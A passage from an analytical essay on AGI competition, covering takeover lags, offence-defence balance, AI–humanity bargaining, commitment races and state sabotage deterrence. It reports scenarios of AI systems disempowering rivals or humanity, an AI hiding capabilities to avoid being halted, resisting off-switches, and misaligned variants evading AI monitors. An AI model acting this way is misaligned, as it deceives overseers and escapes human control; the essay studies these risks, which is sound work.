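where C₁ and C₂ are the computing power that leader and laggard spend on the fight, and m measures how decisive an advantage is. If the leader spends twice as much, it wins 67% of the time when m is 1 and 97% of the time when m is 5. A takeoff that widens the gap then improves the leader's odds, as Bostrom says.

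An earlier start guarantees less than the simple formula suggests if the two systems' takeoff times differ. Take the case with a lag of 60 days, an attack time of 6 days and a defence time of 3 days, in which the leader was almost certain to win. If the second AGI gets through takeoff 60 days faster by copying what the first one did, its defence is ready three days before the attack. The alignment tax that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention might also slow a careful leader, because the extra constraints that keep a system's goals in line with human ones may make it slightly less capable.

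### Whether attack is easier than defence

The comparison between AT and DT is a version of the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack relative to defending. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use cybersecurity to estimate this balance, because hacking is one of the main ways AI agents might fight. They think the attacker has the advantage when both sides invest little. Suppose a piece of software has 100 flaws, all equally hard to find, and each side has time to find one. The defender is safe only if both find the same flaw, which happens one time in a hundred.

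With enough investment, the balance may shift toward the defender, an effect described by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe. A defender that finds and fixes all 100 flaws can't be hacked through any of them. But the shift may come very late. If each side independently finds 99 of the 100 flaws, the defender is safe only if both missed the same one, which happens one time in a hundred. Real flaws differ in difficulty, and both sides tend to find the easy ones first, which helps the defender.

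A defence also has to reach the machines it protects. *Open-weight models* (Epoch AI, October 2026) reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes, but users had not yet received the updates. The main delay evidently came after the fixes were written, and publishing them helped the attacker. This supports DT > AT for one kind of software during one kind of delay. Breaking into a browser is still very far from permanently disempowering an AGI, which might have backups and could patch itself at once.

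People who work with open-weight models disagree about whether they help defenders more than attackers. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used an earlier Chinese model to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, who opposes the open release of dangerous capabilities, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics within a week and a hospital can't. Both may be right, since a well-funded AI developer could reuse its defenses at scale, while the hospitals and power grids that a rival might threaten would adapt more slowly.

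### Which outcome is safer for humanity

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer several systems to one. Suppose each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If a single system takes control, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If many systems survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and people may be able to influence events by joining coalitions, as small states do. But the systems, aligned or not, may get stuck in a long war, with humanity as a civilian casualty. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that gambling on one system would be safer if such a war is likely enough.

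Let q be the chance that several systems end up in a war that humanity does not survive, and s the chance that humanity does well if they avoid one. Several systems are then better when

(1 − q)s > 0.1.

This holds as long as the chance of such a war is below 80% if s is 50%, or below about 33% if s is 15%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether an aligned minority could protect people from the misaligned majority.

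The argument also assumes that whether one system is aligned doesn't depend on whether the others are. If every developer uses similar methods, nearly all the systems may be aligned, or nearly none, so having more of them offers little insurance and adds the risk of war. More varied systems would provide better insurance, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that they may be harder to align, because a method that works on one may not work on another. More AGI projects would shorten the lag, but would make it harder for humanity to agree never to build such systems, or to catch and disable dangerous ones.

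*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, adds political dangers to the case against a single dominant system. One organisation with ultimate power could lock in its own values, attract ruthless people to the top, and become a single point of failure. Even the prospect of its takeover might provoke a pre-emptive strike. The essay also lists dangers of a multipolar outcome, including the spread of weapons and a continuing risk that one of the AGIs will attempt a takeover. It gives no probabilities, and its claim that researchers have neglected multipolar paths is easier to accept than any overall ranking of the two outcomes.

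Clifton's presumption is compatible with Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's preference, because he is concerned with failures of cooperation and they are concerned with humanity losing control. A world with several systems could well be safer overall, even if commitment races happen only in such a world.

### Leads and lags in 2026

Current models aren't AGIs in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's sense, but their release dates show how closely developers follow one another. Epoch AI has tracked how long each leading model stayed at the top of its capabilities index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models took the lead in turn and kept it for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

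The seven-week figure is for individual models, and a rival company can take longer to catch up because companies often overtake their own models. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* treats GPT-4's long lead as the time a rival needed, which is reasonable because an Anthropic model ended it. But OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024 before OpenAI's own o1 replaced it, so the company led for at least 194 days in a row, although neither model led for a hundred. On the other hand, Epoch counts even a tiny improvement as a new lead, and some of these differences fall within the margin of error. In its June 2026 data, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, which is practically a tie. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes a different index, ranked Anthropic's latest model first and OpenAI's second.

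The gap between countries is larger. American companies have built every leading model on the index since 2023, and according to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, are somewhat closer to the leading models. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the leading closed models since January, a gap of 8 points on the index, or about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

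The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability separately in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It found that recent open models perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Its size depends on the task. On short tests of specific skills, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model four months older. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI has more confidence in the short tests, because it has many more of them, and the simulated network had no active defenders. AISI warns against inferring anything about other capabilities from these results.

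Later results don't suggest that open models have caught up. In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's cyber index, six to seven months behind. The Decoder reports that in a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, another Chinese open model, Kimi K3, did better than GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading US models at offensive cyber tasks.

### Why a benchmark lag is not the lag in the formula

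In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, LT runs from the start of the first AGI's takeoff to the start of the second's. Benchmark comparisons use release dates, but developers may use a model internally for months before releasing it. A measured gap of four months is really seven if the leader held its model back for three months and the follower released immediately, but it is still four if both held back for the same time. Tech Jacks Solutions, summarising Epoch AI's work, says the real lag of open models may exceed four months because of such delays.

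A follower may also depend on the leader's releases. Training one model on another's outputs, known as distillation, can produce good benchmark scores without all the abilities those scores are meant to measure. A follower that relied on distillation would fall further behind if the leader stopped releasing its best systems, as a leader close to AGI might.

A lag of a given length matters more when AI accelerates research. Suppose two laboratories follow the same path four months apart, and each begins to work four times as fast once its AI systems reach a certain level. The second laboratory still reaches every later milestone four months after the first, so the lag in the formula hasn't changed. But by the time the second laboratory starts to accelerate, the leader has made 16 months' worth of progress at the old speed and has probably become much quicker at planning an attack. If the leader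 also has more computing power, the lag itself may grow.

AISI instead treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Here the leader is the defender. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's extended model, a laggard's attack on a leader that is defending itself succeeds only if AT + LT < DT. If criminals needed one month to mount an attack once they had a suitable open model, a lag of four to seven months would give defenders five to eight months to prepare. A long lag can therefore protect a peaceful leader's neighbours from everyone behind it, but it can also leave them defenceless if the leader turns aggressive.

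### Lags that leave a short contest

A lead can be too short for the leader to dominate safely but still long enough to prevent a stable balance. Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 20, counting from the day the leader completes its takeoff.

| Lag | Laggard completes takeoff | Leader can attack | Laggard's defence is ready | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | Day 60 | Day 30 | Day 80 | The leader wins before it has a rival |
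| 20 days | Day 20 | Day 30 | Day 40 | The leader can win, but both can act for ten days first |
| 5 days | Day 5 | Day 30 | Day 25 | The laggard secures itself in time |

With a lag of 60 days no second AGI is around to race against, though even a dominant system may still have reason to bargain with weaker parties. With a lag of 5 days the likely result is a balance between two protected systems, provided that the leader can't speed up its attack by more than five days. In between, the laggard is already active but will lose if it just waits. This happens when

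AT − DT < LT < AT,

which here means a lag of between 10 and 30 days. The range widens as defence gets slower. If defence took 3 days, only lags between 27 and 30 days would fall in it, and if defence took longer than attack, any lag shorter than the attack time would.

During those ten days the laggard can't disempower the leader, because its attack wouldn't be ready until day 50. It may be able to do lesser harm much sooner, such as destroying data centres or sabotaging infrastructure that both sides need. The model leaves out this lesser harm, but a commitment race doesn't require either side to be able to win. Before the leader is ready to strike, the laggard gains if it can commit itself to retaliating. The leader gains if it can commit itself to a demand before the laggard is protected. If each side needs two weeks to confirm the other's commitments, both have to decide without knowing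 them. They also have little future relationship to protect, since a successful attack would end it.

Whether today's lags would fall in this range depends mostly on how long an attack takes, which nobody has measured. Suppose the gaps between AGIs resembled those between current models, and that an attack took six months and a defence three. A laggard seven weeks behind would secure itself in time, one four months behind would have about two months of shared exposure, and one seven months behind would arrive too late. If an attack took only a month, the leader would win in all three cases.

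The AGIs might not know which case they are in. A leader that expects its attack to take one month may see no need to negotiate with a rival four months behind. If the attack actually takes six months, the rival will arrive while the leader is still preparing, and the leader may already have locked in its demands.

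## Bargains that remain when one AI system dominates

A system that can overrule everyone has no rival to race against, but that doesn't necessarily end bargaining. People may have to agree on the system's purpose before they build it. Humanity may still be able to harm it while it is gaining power. Its copies may come into conflict with one another, and it may one day meet a power that developed beyond its reach.

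### Building one system together

Torges sees two ways for AI developers to keep their systems from fighting. They can build separate systems that bargain in compatible ways, or they can build one system together, through anything from a shared engineering project to a full merger. If every developer joins, there is only one system and so no bargaining between systems. Torges tentatively prefers building one system together, partly because developers would find it much harder to back out.

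But the developers first have to agree on whose aims the system will serve, or how to share ownership of it. If the system later becomes dominant, a developer with a bad deal can't renegotiate, so this may be the last bargain that matters to any of them. Developers also have reason to bargain hard over terms that are difficult to undo, as in Fearon's model, where states bargain hard only over agreements that would hold. Any developer can also threaten to stay out, and doing so would bring back a second system.

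Torges thinks today's developers are still better placed to make such a deal than later AI systems will be, because the developers know so little about which arrangement would favour them. Suppose one charter for the joint system would be worth 60 to a developer, another would be worth 40, and failing to agree would be worth nothing. A developer that knows which charter is which can gain 20 by securing the better one. A developer that is only 55% confident which is better values them at 51 and 49, so it has just 2 to gain. This kind of ignorance can therefore help when the parties commit jointly, although it makes commitments dangerous when each party commits separately.

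Torges knows of no case in which separate parties merged, or built one system instead of several, to solve a coordination problem. Governments have pooled projects for other reasons. Britain joined the American atomic bomb programme because it couldn't build a bomb alone, and European countries shared the facilities at CERN because none of them could afford them alone. A joint system also needs an administration that can make separate teams work as one, which gets harder with every developer that joins. Torges is fairly optimistic only if the developers are few, include no states, and understand what is at stake.

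If people negotiate, a commitment race seems unlikely, because they can read each other's offers before signing and can usually back down. If the talks fail, the developers are left with separate systems, which is dangerous but not yet a catastrophe. The risk is greater if AI systems negotiate. A 2026 essay, *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, lists things AIs might bargain over, including the model spec of a jointly trained successor (the document that sets out how it should behave). Each AI might be able to bind itself to minimum terms for the successor before it knows the other's terms.

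### A rising system and humanity

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein, who co-developed the Lag-Attack-Defense model, imagines AI systems that can reason strategically, are about as powerful as people, and have goals that conflict with humanity's. He asks why the two sides wouldn't simply make a deal, since war destroys things they both want.

He uses Fearon's bargaining model of war. The winner of a war takes everything in dispute except a fraction d, which the fighting destroys. If the AI wins with probability p, war is worth p(1 − d) to the AI and (1 − p)(1 − d) to humanity. When p is 50% and d is 20%, each side expects 40 units out of 100 from fighting, so both prefer any deal that gives the AI between 40 and 60.

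This range disappears if the two sides are too optimistic about winning. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of the 100 units at stake, and the AI puts its own chance of winning at 70% while humanity puts its own at 60%. The AI then wants at least 56 units and humanity at least 48, which is more than the 100 available. With losses of this size, no deal is possible once the two estimates add up to more than 125%.

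Goldstein expects errors like this to be common. Benchmark scores don't translate easily into odds of winning a war, and nobody has fought such a war. Developers can't fully explain how their systems reach decisions, and people and AIs may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. He also expects many people to assume that an AI could never be more than a docile tool. If humanity puts its chance of winning at 100%, no deal is possible once the AI puts its own chance above 25%.

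Goldstein's other concern is commitment, since an AI that is becoming stronger may be unable to convince people that it will keep to today's terms. Some of the most likely disputes are also about power itself, such as whether an AI may improve itself or whether people get an off-switch. Even a compromise on either would change the balance of power.

The two sides might also struggle to limit a war once it began. Human enemies have often relied on focal points, or obvious places to stop, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Restraint is therefore worthwhile only if the other side is more than 50% likely to show it too. Two countries can agree to spare each other's cities, but an AI may have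 no cities of its own, and its data centres may be in human cities.

None of this amounts to a commitment race. Misjudging an opponent's strength and being unable to promise peace are separate causes of war in Clifton's taxonomy. Failing to limit a war is closer to a commitment race because it is a failure of coordination, but the power to commit would help prevent it. If one side visibly committed to a limited war, the other would do best to fight a limited war too, and neither could gain by committing to a total one. A race also requires a dispute over the terms of peace. For instance, each side might commit to controlling 60% of the world's computing power before learning what the other had done.

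Goldstein's proposals follow from his three causes:

- To reduce misjudgement, he suggests better measurement of AI capabilities, research into how AI systems reach their decisions, war games, and systems that analyse evidence much as people do.
- To limit shifts in power, he would cap the growth of capabilities and restrict AI systems' ability to improve other AI systems.
- To create focal points, he would separate civilian from military AIs and perhaps give AIs a territory, such as Antarctica. He also revives the physicist Leo Szilard's idea of publishing a price list, which in this case might match each human city with a computing cluster.

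He also suggests giving AIs property rights, so that both sides have trade to lose, and a place in democratic institutions.

The cap looks the most useful for avoiding war, since slower growth would also give people time to correct their estimates. Measurement could backfire, because if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, a highly capable AI may have reason to hide its abilities whether or not it shares human goals, as Mohseni (2026) shows in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. Evaluations would then fail to reveal capability just when people needed to know it. Giving AIs territory would give them something to lose, but also somewhere to fight from.

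Goldstein limits his argument to AIs that are neither much weaker nor much stronger than humanity. A much stronger AI may have little reason to negotiate with people, just as people don't negotiate with ants before stepping on an ant-hill. In his model, the range of deals that both sides would accept is always as wide as the share of the disputed goods that war would destroy, whatever each side's chance of winning. If the AI is certain to win and war would destroy only 0.1% of the goods, it will accept nothing below 99.9%, so people can bargain for at most 0.1%. If people can't hurt the AI at all, there is nothing to bargain over, and committing to resist gains them nothing.

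Peace may not protect people either. Mohseni points out that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, and for people this may be less than they had before AI. In his model, an AI that doesn't care about people will leave them as well off as before only if

x < (1 − θ) + γ.

Here x is the share of resources people need to be as well off as they were, 1 − θ is the fraction of its output that the AI would lose without human cooperation, and γ is the fraction that people could destroy if talks failed. Suppose people need 10% of resources, the AI would lose 5% of its output without them, and they could destroy another 3%. Their leverage totals 8%, short of the 10% they need. If the AI's output then grows tenfold and the damage people can do stays the same, γ falls from 3% to 0.3%.

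Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that human leverage shrinks as AI improves. If it does, people would do best to bind AI systems to future terms while people can still halt development, because later terms will reflect the AI's greater power. The danger then is that the AI can't bind itself, or that nobody makes it do so in time.

### Copies and factions

A dominant AI might run as thousands of copies, which could in principle turn against one another. If they all want the same thing for the world, they have no dispute over how to divide resources. For example, two copies that both want as many theorems proved as possible don't care which of them controls a given computer. Identical code doesn't guarantee shared goals, because two copies of the same program could each want wealth for a different owner. Torges adds that shared goals are enough only if the systems also have common knowledge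 of them, meaning that each knows the goals are the same, knows that the other knows it, and so on. A copy that suspects someone has tampered with another may still prepare for a fight.

Copies with competing aims may avoid conflict because they think alike. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) gives the example of two agents with identical source code in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent's choice is strong evidence of the other's, so an agent that follows evidential decision theory, which judges an action partly by what it indicates about the world, will cooperate.

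The same reasoning can stop a commitment race. In the opening section's example, a party could commit to taking 60 of a pie worth 100, but if both parties did so, both got nothing. Suppose a copy believes that another copy will make the same choice as it does with probability r, and will otherwise hold back. Committing is then worth 60(1 − r) on average and holding back is worth 50, so the copy should hold back if r is above 1/6. A copy that considers only what its choice causes will ignore the resemblance and commit.

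Retraining can weaken this resemblance. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of simple agents to cooperate, then matched some of them with partners from other training runs. Agents from different runs typically still cooperated when a game had one obvious way to do so. When it had several ways that favoured different players, they did somewhat worse even if they had the same idea of a good joint outcome, and much worse if their ideas differed.

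One of these games shows how reasonable ideas about the best outcome can conflict. If both players choose the first option, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose the second, they get 2 each, and if their choices differ, they get nothing. The first option gives the higher total, the second gives more to the worse-off player, and a coin toss between the two options maximises the product of the players' expected gains. The agents were tiny by today's standards and knew each other's rewards, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often large systems would fail in this way.

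Competition among a system's variants could also make their aims diverge. In another part of Mohseni's model, variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Suppose aligned variants leave 10% to people and misaligned ones leave nothing. If monitors catch half of the misaligned variants and take 60% of their resources, the average penalty is 30%, and misaligned variants can't spread. If monitors catch only one in ten, the penalty is 6%, less than the 10% that misaligned variants gain by leaving people nothing, so they spread. When the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population, monitoring gets worse as misaligned variants multiply. In the example with a 30% penalty, misaligned variants then take over if their share exceeds two thirds.

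Factions that share the same data centres lack some of the conditions for a race. They may be able to inspect each other's code quickly, they expect to deal with each other for a long time, and a central authority may be able to overrule them. Branches that settle far apart and lose touch are more worrying, because their aims could diverge without either knowing what the other had locked in.

### Powers that meet after developing apart

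Distance creates a verification delay that no technology can remove. The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light-years away, so news of a commitment made there would take more than four years to arrive. In *The Commitment Races problem*, two AGIs go to war when they meet because one has bound itself to the Nash solution, which maximizes the product of the parties' gains, and the other to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of its best case.

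The two standards often agree. In the game where players could get 4 and 1 or 2 and 2, both standards select the coin toss. When A and B can each use all 100 units, both standards give each party 50. But if B can use only 50 units, as in the opening section's example, Nash's formula still gives B 50, while Kalai-Smorodinsky gives B 33.3.

Supporters of Nash's formula can argue that removing options nobody would have chosen shouldn't affect the result, since B was only going to get 50 anyway. Those who prefer Kalai-Smorodinsky can reply that B should get less because its best possible gain has halved. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution drops the principle that irrelevant alternatives shouldn't matter and instead requires monotonicity, which roughly means that a party shouldn't lose when its options improve.

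Nash's formula can break that rule. Suppose two parties can have 75 each, or 100 for either one and nothing for the other, or any lottery between these outcomes. Both formulas give each party 75. If a discovery then lets A get 100 and B get 70, Nash's formula gives that outcome, and B loses 5 even though every earlier option is still available. Kalai-Smorodinsky instead uses a lottery that gives each party about 77 on average. A clever and well-meaning system could reasonably adopt either formula.

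Whether two systems clash also depends on which system uses which standard. In the opening section's example, A followed Kalai-Smorodinsky and B followed Nash, so their demands clashed. If they swap standards, A demands 50 and B demands 33.3, leaving 16.7 units unclaimed. Systems that choose a standard before knowing their position may therefore avoid a clash by luck. A system that already knows its position has a motive to choose the standard that favours it, which makes a clash more likely.

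Two systems that use the same formula can still make incompatible demands if they disagree about the facts they put into it. Suppose both use Nash's formula to divide 100 units that each can use in full. If A would keep 20 units without a deal and B would keep none, the formula gives A 60 and B 40. But if B believes A would also keep none, B will demand 50 while A demands 60, for a total of 110.

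Stastny and colleagues tried to reduce such clashes by giving each agent a set of acceptable standards instead of one, so that it could switch when it noticed its partner following a different standard. This greatly improved cooperation, and coordination failed only when the partners had no standard in common. But a partner that accepts only one standard can exploit an agent that accepts two, because the more flexible agent ends up following its partner. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes a less rigid alternative, in which agents make partial commitments early, such as to impartiality, and settle the details after learning more about the other side.

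A late meeting isn't necessarily one-shot, since two distant powers might gain a great deal from centuries of trade. But in Kokotajlo's story, they made binding commitments before they knew about this opportunity, and they can no longer change course to take it.

The most speculative possibility is that powers bargain without meeting. Treutlein imagines Alice and Bob, who live in separate worlds but care about what happens in both. Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Alice's goal benefits equally from every unit, while Bob's benefits less from each additional one. If each serves only their own goal, Alice gets a utility of 10 and Bob gets about 3.2. Under the Nash solution, Alice spends 1.85 units on Bob's goal and Bob spends 3.15 on Alice's, raising her utility to about 11.3 and his to about 3.8. They can't exchange messages or enforce a deal, so each has to predict whether the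 other will cooperate, either by simulating the other's reasoning or by relying on the similarity between them.

Kokotajlo expects commitment races to be worst among such agents, which can't bluff. He thinks they would want to become "updateless" as soon as possible. An updateless agent follows the policies it would have chosen before learning about its own situation. Becoming updateless therefore amounts to making many commitments at once, and the agent has to decide how long to think before making them. Treutlein likewise thinks an agent's predictions about others may depend on its own commitments, so it can't simply finish predicting and then choose.

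Treutlein also sees some hope for agents that can't communicate. They may look for the most obvious solution, and a simple formula backed by plausible principles could become a focal point. He thinks the Nash solution is a good candidate. But the agents would also have to agree on what happens without a deal, which is unclear when nobody negotiates. If they assume that each would do whatever most improved its bargaining position, the Nash solution can leave one of them worse off than if each had pursued its own goals.

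All of this requires distant agents that can predict each other accurately without contact and that act on those predictions. Treutlein thinks bargaining through mutual simulation is probably feasible only for superhuman AI. Kokotajlo, who calls this kind of trade acausal, says the problem may be big "especially if acausal trade turns out to be a real thing". If it is real, dominance on Earth would not prevent it, and Torges acknowledges that even a joint system built by every developer might have such bargains to make.

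## Rival states when one side may soon pull ahead

Governments may bargain over AI well before any AI system could overrule humanity. This bargaining could be one-shot even though governments have dealt with one another for generations and expect to keep doing so. The prospect of later negotiations restrains a government only if it thinks it will still have influence in them. If it believes that AI will soon let a rival dominate it, the current negotiation may be the last in which it has leverage over that rival.

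### Fearon's puzzle and Powell's answer

Goldstein's argument about AI and humanity started from work on states. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that under very broad conditions there are settlements that rational states would prefer to a costly and risky fight. Two of the causes in Clifton's taxonomy, private information and the inability to commit, come from Fearon's explanation of why states sometimes fail to reach such a settlement.

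*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) argues that scholars had relied too heavily on private information to explain war. That explanation fits long wars poorly, since each side should learn how strong the other is after a few years of fighting, and it reads oddly when applied to some historical cases. Powell emphasized commitment problems instead, and found the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in relative power, behind several kinds of conflict. A declining state may attack before it gets weaker. A state may strike because whoever moves first gains an advantage. And two states may fight over something that is itself a source of power, since whichever gives way now will bargain from a weaker position later.

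Advanced computer chips look like a case of the last kind, because a country that gives up access to them in exchange for a promise also gives up some of its ability to enforce that promise.

### A worked example of a power shift

Suppose two states are dividing something that yields 1 unit a year. Each counts next year's unit as worth 0.9 of this year's, so the whole stream is worth

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10.

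The winner of a war would take the entire stream, worth 10 units, and each side would lose 1 unit, once, from the fighting. If each has an even chance of winning today, fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to each side. That totals 8, so war wastes 2 of the 10 units.

Now suppose one state expects its chance of winning to drop to p′ next year and stay there. If it keeps the peace, the most its rival can give it this year is the whole unit. From next year on, the stronger rival has no reason to offer more than the declining state could get by fighting then, which is 10p′ − 1. Waiting is therefore worth at most

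1 + 0.9(10p′ − 1) = 0.1 + 9p′.

The declining state fights if this is less than 4, which happens when p′ is below 3.9/9, or about 43%.

| Chance of winning next year | Value of war next year | Value of waiting | Choice, if war now is worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 3.5 | 4.15 | Wait |
| 43.3% | 3.33 | 4 | Indifferent |
| 30% | 2 | 2.8 | Fight |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | Fight |

So an expected drop of about seven percentage points is enough to start a war that both sides know to be wasteful.

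In the last row of the table, the states could do better than war if the rising state handed over this year's unit and a third of every later one. The declining state would get 1 + 9/3 = 4, as much as from war, and the rising state would keep 6 instead of the 4 it gets by fighting. But next year the declining state can get nothing from a war, so it has no way to enforce its claim to a third.

The speed of the shift matters more than its total size. If the declining state's chance of winning falls from 50% to 10% in ten yearly steps of four points, it never fights. After the first step its chance is 46%, so waiting is worth 4.24 against 4 for war, and waiting remains better at every later step. The rival can compensate it for each year's small loss, but could not offer enough in one year to make up for a sudden drop of forty points.

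The losses from fighting do little to deter a preventive war unless they are very heavy. Raising them from 1 to 3 for each side lowers the threshold only from 43% to about 41%, because a state that postpones a war mostly postpones the losses too. But if each side would lose more than 4, fighting today is worth less than the one unit the state can get by keeping the peace this year, so it waits no matter how far it expects to fall.

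### When the rival may win everything

If the rival had a decisive strategic advantage by next year, the declining state's chance of winning then would be close to zero. Waiting would be worth at most 1, so fighting today would be better for any state with more than a 20% chance of winning now.

It doesn't have to be sure that the breakthrough is coming. Let q be the probability that the rival gains such an advantage within the year, and suppose that otherwise nothing changes and war is still worth 4. Waiting is now worth

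1 + 0.9 × 4(1 − q) = 4.6 − 3.6q,

so the state fights once q is above one in six. If it could count on an even share, worth 5, in a future without a breakthrough, the threshold would rise to one in three. Either way, a government that thinks its rival will probably fail may still prefer to attack.

The government acts on the q it believes in, and beliefs about AI leads seem to change little in response to evidence. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be to slow down comfortably. Nobody had a clear answer. Evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones over the past year, she writes, but many Americans worry that benchmarks miss some hidden Chinese advantage. She argues that much of this worry comes from mistaking ambitions for achievements and resources for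 useful capabilities.

If she is right, a larger American lead may do little to ease Washington's fear of falling behind, and it would give Beijing better grounds for the same fear. Tighter export controls make this worse in one respect, because they increase how far China must expect to fall behind even as they reduce the chance that the United States does.

A state that fears a rival's breakthrough has alternatives to war. It can accept the shift in power, as the Soviet leadership did between 1989 and 1991, or Britain did when the United States overtook it. Before anyone deploys the decisive system, the state can try to agree with its rival on what the system will be used for. It can threaten sanctions or an attack. Or it can quietly sabotage the rival's project.

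The model gives some idea of when it makes sense for a state that is falling behind to accept the shift, seek an agreement, or use threats and sabotage. Acceptance is reasonable if the new leader will probably leave the loser alone, as Britain could expect of the United States. An agreement is better than war for both sides if it will last. Threats and sabotage are attractive because they may stop the shift while destroying only a small fraction of what a war would, and some strategists would like to base a stable peace on them.

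### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes an arrangement called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state would refrain from a bid for dominance because its rivals would sabotage the attempt. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other could still retaliate.

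*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains why both sides might accept this vulnerability. If each side keeps a way to disable the other's AI, either would need a much larger lead before it could gain by breaking away. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty rested on similar reasoning. It restricted defences against nuclear missiles, so that each superpower remained exposed to the other's retaliation.

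A little arithmetic shows how much this asks of the threat. Suppose the leading state can keep an even share worth 5, or make a dash for dominance worth 10. If a rival sabotages the dash, the leader ends up with 3. When the probability of successful sabotage is s, the dash is worth

10(1 − s) + 3s = 10 − 7s,

and the leader holds back only if s is above five sevenths, or about 71%. To succeed, the rival has to notice the dash in time, decide to act, and do enough damage. If each of these has a 90% chance given the one before, s is 73% and deterrence just holds. If each has an 80% chance, s is 51% and the leader goes ahead.

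It is hard for a state to notice that a rival is about to pull ahead. The first Soviet atomic test in 1949 came sooner than Washington expected, and Western governments missed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme for years. In the late 1950s, Americans made the opposite error and feared a "missile gap" that didn't exist. A nuclear programme at least needs reactors or enrichment plants, whereas an AI project can run in data centres that also do a great deal of ordinary work, and the step that matters may be a better algorithm. Forethought also worries that a state could amass the key technologies in secret.

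False alarms are also a problem. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that the rival is making a dash, and that intelligence services catch 90% of real dashes but also raise the alarm in 10% of years without one. Only about a third of alarms are then genuine (4.5 out of every 14). In the power-shift model, a state that expected no more from peace than its war value would attack on such an alarm, because its threshold was a one-in-six chance of a dash, and about two-thirds of these attacks would follow false alarms.

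A state deciding whether to act needs a red line, a point beyond which its rival has gone too far. A nuclear test is a clear event, but AI capability grows through many training runs and software changes, and no single one need look decisive. If the state sets its red line early, it will be threatening a project that may be harmless and its threats will sound unconvincing, but if it waits longer, the rival may already be able to defend itself. The two sides can also disagree about whether the rival has crossed the line.

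Sabotage often only delays a rival. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked many of Iran's uranium centrifuges and set its nuclear programme back, but Iran continued the programme. A delay is still useful if it turns a sudden shift in power into a gradual one, because the gradual decline in the worked example never led to war. If it only postpones the same sudden shift by a year, the declining state will face the same choice again, against a rival that has learned to protect itself.

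The saboteur can make its threat more frightening by making it less limited. If sabotage were likely to escalate into a war that left the leader at −5 instead of 3, the dash would be worth 10 − 15s, and a one-in-three chance of retaliation would be enough to deter it. But the saboteur would suffer in that war too, so it may not act, and the leader can work this out. An attack on a data centre's power supply may also black out a city, and the government under attack has to guess whether a larger attack will follow.

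A state can make a doubtful threat credible by making itself unable to withdraw it. The problem then shifts from an inability to commit to a race to commit first. One state might bind itself to destroy any computing cluster above a certain size, while its rival binds itself to treat any attack on its clusters as an act of war and starts building. Either would probably have changed its plans if it had learned of the other's commitment first, but secrecy about clusters and military plans makes it less likely that either will find out in time.

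### Sharing the future before anyone knows who will win

An agreement could remove the motive for both racing ahead and sabotage. Forethought argues that two great powers may have a good chance of reaching one while neither knows which of them will pull ahead, and that this chance will disappear as the likely leader becomes clear.

In Forethought's example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. Each has a 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, which would bring the winner 10,000 units and leave the loser with 1. They could agree instead to take 5,000 each. Forethought assumes that both care about the order of magnitude of what they control, so that going from 10 units to 100 is as valuable as going from 100 to 1,000. In mathematical terms, utility is the logarithm of resources. The gamble is then as good as a guaranteed

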